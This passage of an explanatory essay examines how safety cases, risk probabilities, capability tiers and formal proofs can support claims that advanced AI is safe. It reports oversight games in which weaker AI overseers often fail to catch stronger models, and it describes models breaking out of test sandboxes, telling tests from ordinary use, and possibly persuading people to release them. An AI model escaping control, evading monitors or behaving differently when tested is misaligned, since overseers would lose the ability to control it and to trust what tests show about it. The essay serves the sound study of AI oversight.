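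Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, has funded research on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. For the most capable models, the guarantees remain a research goal, and in mid-2026 the methods were neither common nor practical. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, concluded that current methods could not provide strong assurances about how such models behave. Supporters of the approach helped reach that conclusion, since Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark were on the planning committee and Dalrymple contributed.

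### Confidence in a safety case

A developer without a proof can still write a safety case. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how confident anyone could be in one. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases and looking for reasons to doubt them. They applied it to a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.

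The template divides this claim into smaller ones repeatedly, until evidence can support each one. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven parts, all of which had to be right. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. With 95% confidence in each part, the doubts would add up to 35%, leaving only 65% confidence in the whole. A complete safety case with 100 such parts would need 99.95% confidence in each to reach the same 95% overall.

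Barrett and colleagues expected such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about future events. A second argument for the same claim could help. If each argument deserved 90% confidence and their flaws were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. But if both relied on the same mistaken test, the second would add little.

The confidence assigned to each part also needs a basis. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate a probability, compare their reasons and revise their answers. They used language models in place of the experts, which makes the procedure easier for outsiders to inspect and repeat. But repeating it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and models trained on similar text may well overlook the same things. Barrett and colleagues concluded that quantifying confidence is difficult,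 but that trying to do it can improve the safety case.

A more basic problem is that the argument may have gaps. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises safety cases for advanced AI from the standpoint of traditional safety engineering. One cyberattack template it examines gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but doesn't explain why that evidence supports the claim. An assessor can't sensibly give 99.3% confidence to a step that is missing from the argument.

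Their main objection is that AI developers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model, on the grounds that tests found nothing bad enough to stop it. In established industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in testing. For an AI model, such decisions include what to leave out of the training data.

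Supporters of AI safety cases often point out that nuclear power and aviation have used them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this experience is relevant only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. Otherwise, developers may end up with what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

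A safety case can also contain a probability. A developer might claim, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a major cyberattack is at most 1 in 1,000. The claim sets no limit on the risk in the remaining 5% of cases. Barrett and colleagues compare the risk figure to a forecast chance of rain, and the confidence level to the forecaster's record of being right.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for global catastrophes. They pointed out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong. If *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability of a disaster is

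P(disaster) = P(disaster | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(disaster | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(disaster) ≈ 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so a better calculation that lowered the developer's figure to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference. The developer could lower the total by having others check the argument, or by adding a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong. One in a billion would be roughly right only if the chance of a flaw were well below one in a million. Past risk assessments for rockets and reactors left out important causes of failure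 far more often than that.

Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case because some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should handle such fears, reports that one physicist put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one in a million chance that the physicist's argument was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was, the overall probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹⁵. That is still tiny, but it is ten trillion trillion times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

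This calculation shows that 10⁻⁴⁰ was never a believable estimate of the total risk, but not that the collider was dangerous, since a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. It also needs two new figures, the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, and both are usually judgements.

A low risk figure for advanced AI needs more support than a high one. One plausible route to disaster can justify a claim that the risk is at least 1 in 100, but a claim that it is below one in a million has to rule out nearly every route, including those nobody has thought of. So even if all probabilities of an AI disaster are guesses, high figures can deserve more belief than low ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch, accepts that the figures are imprecise and disputed but argues that decision-makers have nothing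 better to work with.

### Numbers, tiers and the word "low"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants developers to calculate the risk of losing control of their systems. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he argued that it should be illegal to build AI with general human-level abilities without at least a quantitative limit on the danger, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without one. The comparison works for harms that researchers can count in a trial, such as side effects, but nobody can run thousands of trials in which people lose control of an AI.

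*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) uses the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a highly capable AI system escapes human control while weaker AI systems are overseeing it. The name comes from a story, which the paper calls apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating a chance of less than 3 in 100,000 that it would ignite the atmosphere.

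To estimate how well such oversight works, the researchers had models play games in which one tries to get something past the other. When the overseer was rated 400 points below its opponent on a chess-style scale, its success rate ranged from 9.4% in a wargame to 51.7% in a debate. The lowest failure rate, 48.3%, is about 16,000 times Compton's figure. The games were simplified and had a single round of oversight, so the results don't measure the real risk of losing control. By the rule of three, an overseer would have to win 100,000 games in a row to support a figure as low as Compton's, and even then the figure would apply only to similar opponents.

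The constant also describes a single test of control, and the total risk grows with each further test. If an AI had a 1% chance of escaping every month, the chance of keeping it under control for ten years would be about 30%.

Regulators and companies mostly use categories instead of probabilities. Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define tiers for each serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do. Anthropic has a similar system. Dalrymple and colleagues describe its level 2 models as showing early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for biological weapons that are too unreliable to be much use, and its level 3 models as substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse. They compare these levels to the safety integrity levels in older standards such as IEC 61508, but each safety integrity level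 has a maximum failure rate. A capability tier is based on tests of what a model can do and includes no estimate of how often harm will result.

A developer can also describe the remaining risk in words. The main claim in the template that Barrett and colleagues examined is that releasing the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and a company might rate the risk as "low". Suppose it bases that rating on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. The new model breaks out in 2 of 100 scenarios, and its predecessor broke out in 30.

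This would be good evidence that the new model behaves better in such tests. It wouldn't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the testers chose scenarios to tempt it, and models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. The word "low" also has no stated range. It could mean 1 in 50 or 1 in a million, so later events can hardly prove it wrong. The FAA, by contrast, put figures on terms such as "extremely improbable", which gave manufacturers a limit that their calculations could fail to meet.

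### Proofs that AI writes about software

AI can also reduce the human work that proofs require. In 2024, proving even fairly simple properties of software still took a lot of specialist work, and Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI systems to do most of it. One of their examples is an AI software engineer that works out what an existing program is meant to do and replaces it with a version proved free of bugs.

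People can accept such proofs without trusting the AI, because a small separate program can check every step. The guarantees are exact but narrow. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't rule out other kinds of bug, or faults in the processor.

A memory error can be defined precisely in terms of the program and the machine alone, but a harmful answer from a language model can't, because the harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do next. Writing proofs faster doesn't supply the missing specification or world model. In the talk mentioned earlier, Tegmark described a partial workaround, in which a program extracts the method a small neural network has learned and rewrites it as ordinary code. The researchers could then prove that the code adds any two numbers correctly. But Tegmark called this a toy example, and the proof applies only to the new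 code, so users would have to run that code in place of the network.

Hatfield-Dodds welcomed verified software but said that it was no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. Verified software can still reduce the damage if that work fails, because a model that tries to break out of its sandbox or attack a hospital's computers will find fewer bugs to exploit if AI has helped engineers to verify the software. In Ord and colleagues' formula, this lowers the risk of a disaster if the argument for the model's good behaviour is wrong. But Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware, and a proof about a sandbox does not stop a model from persuading someone to let it out.
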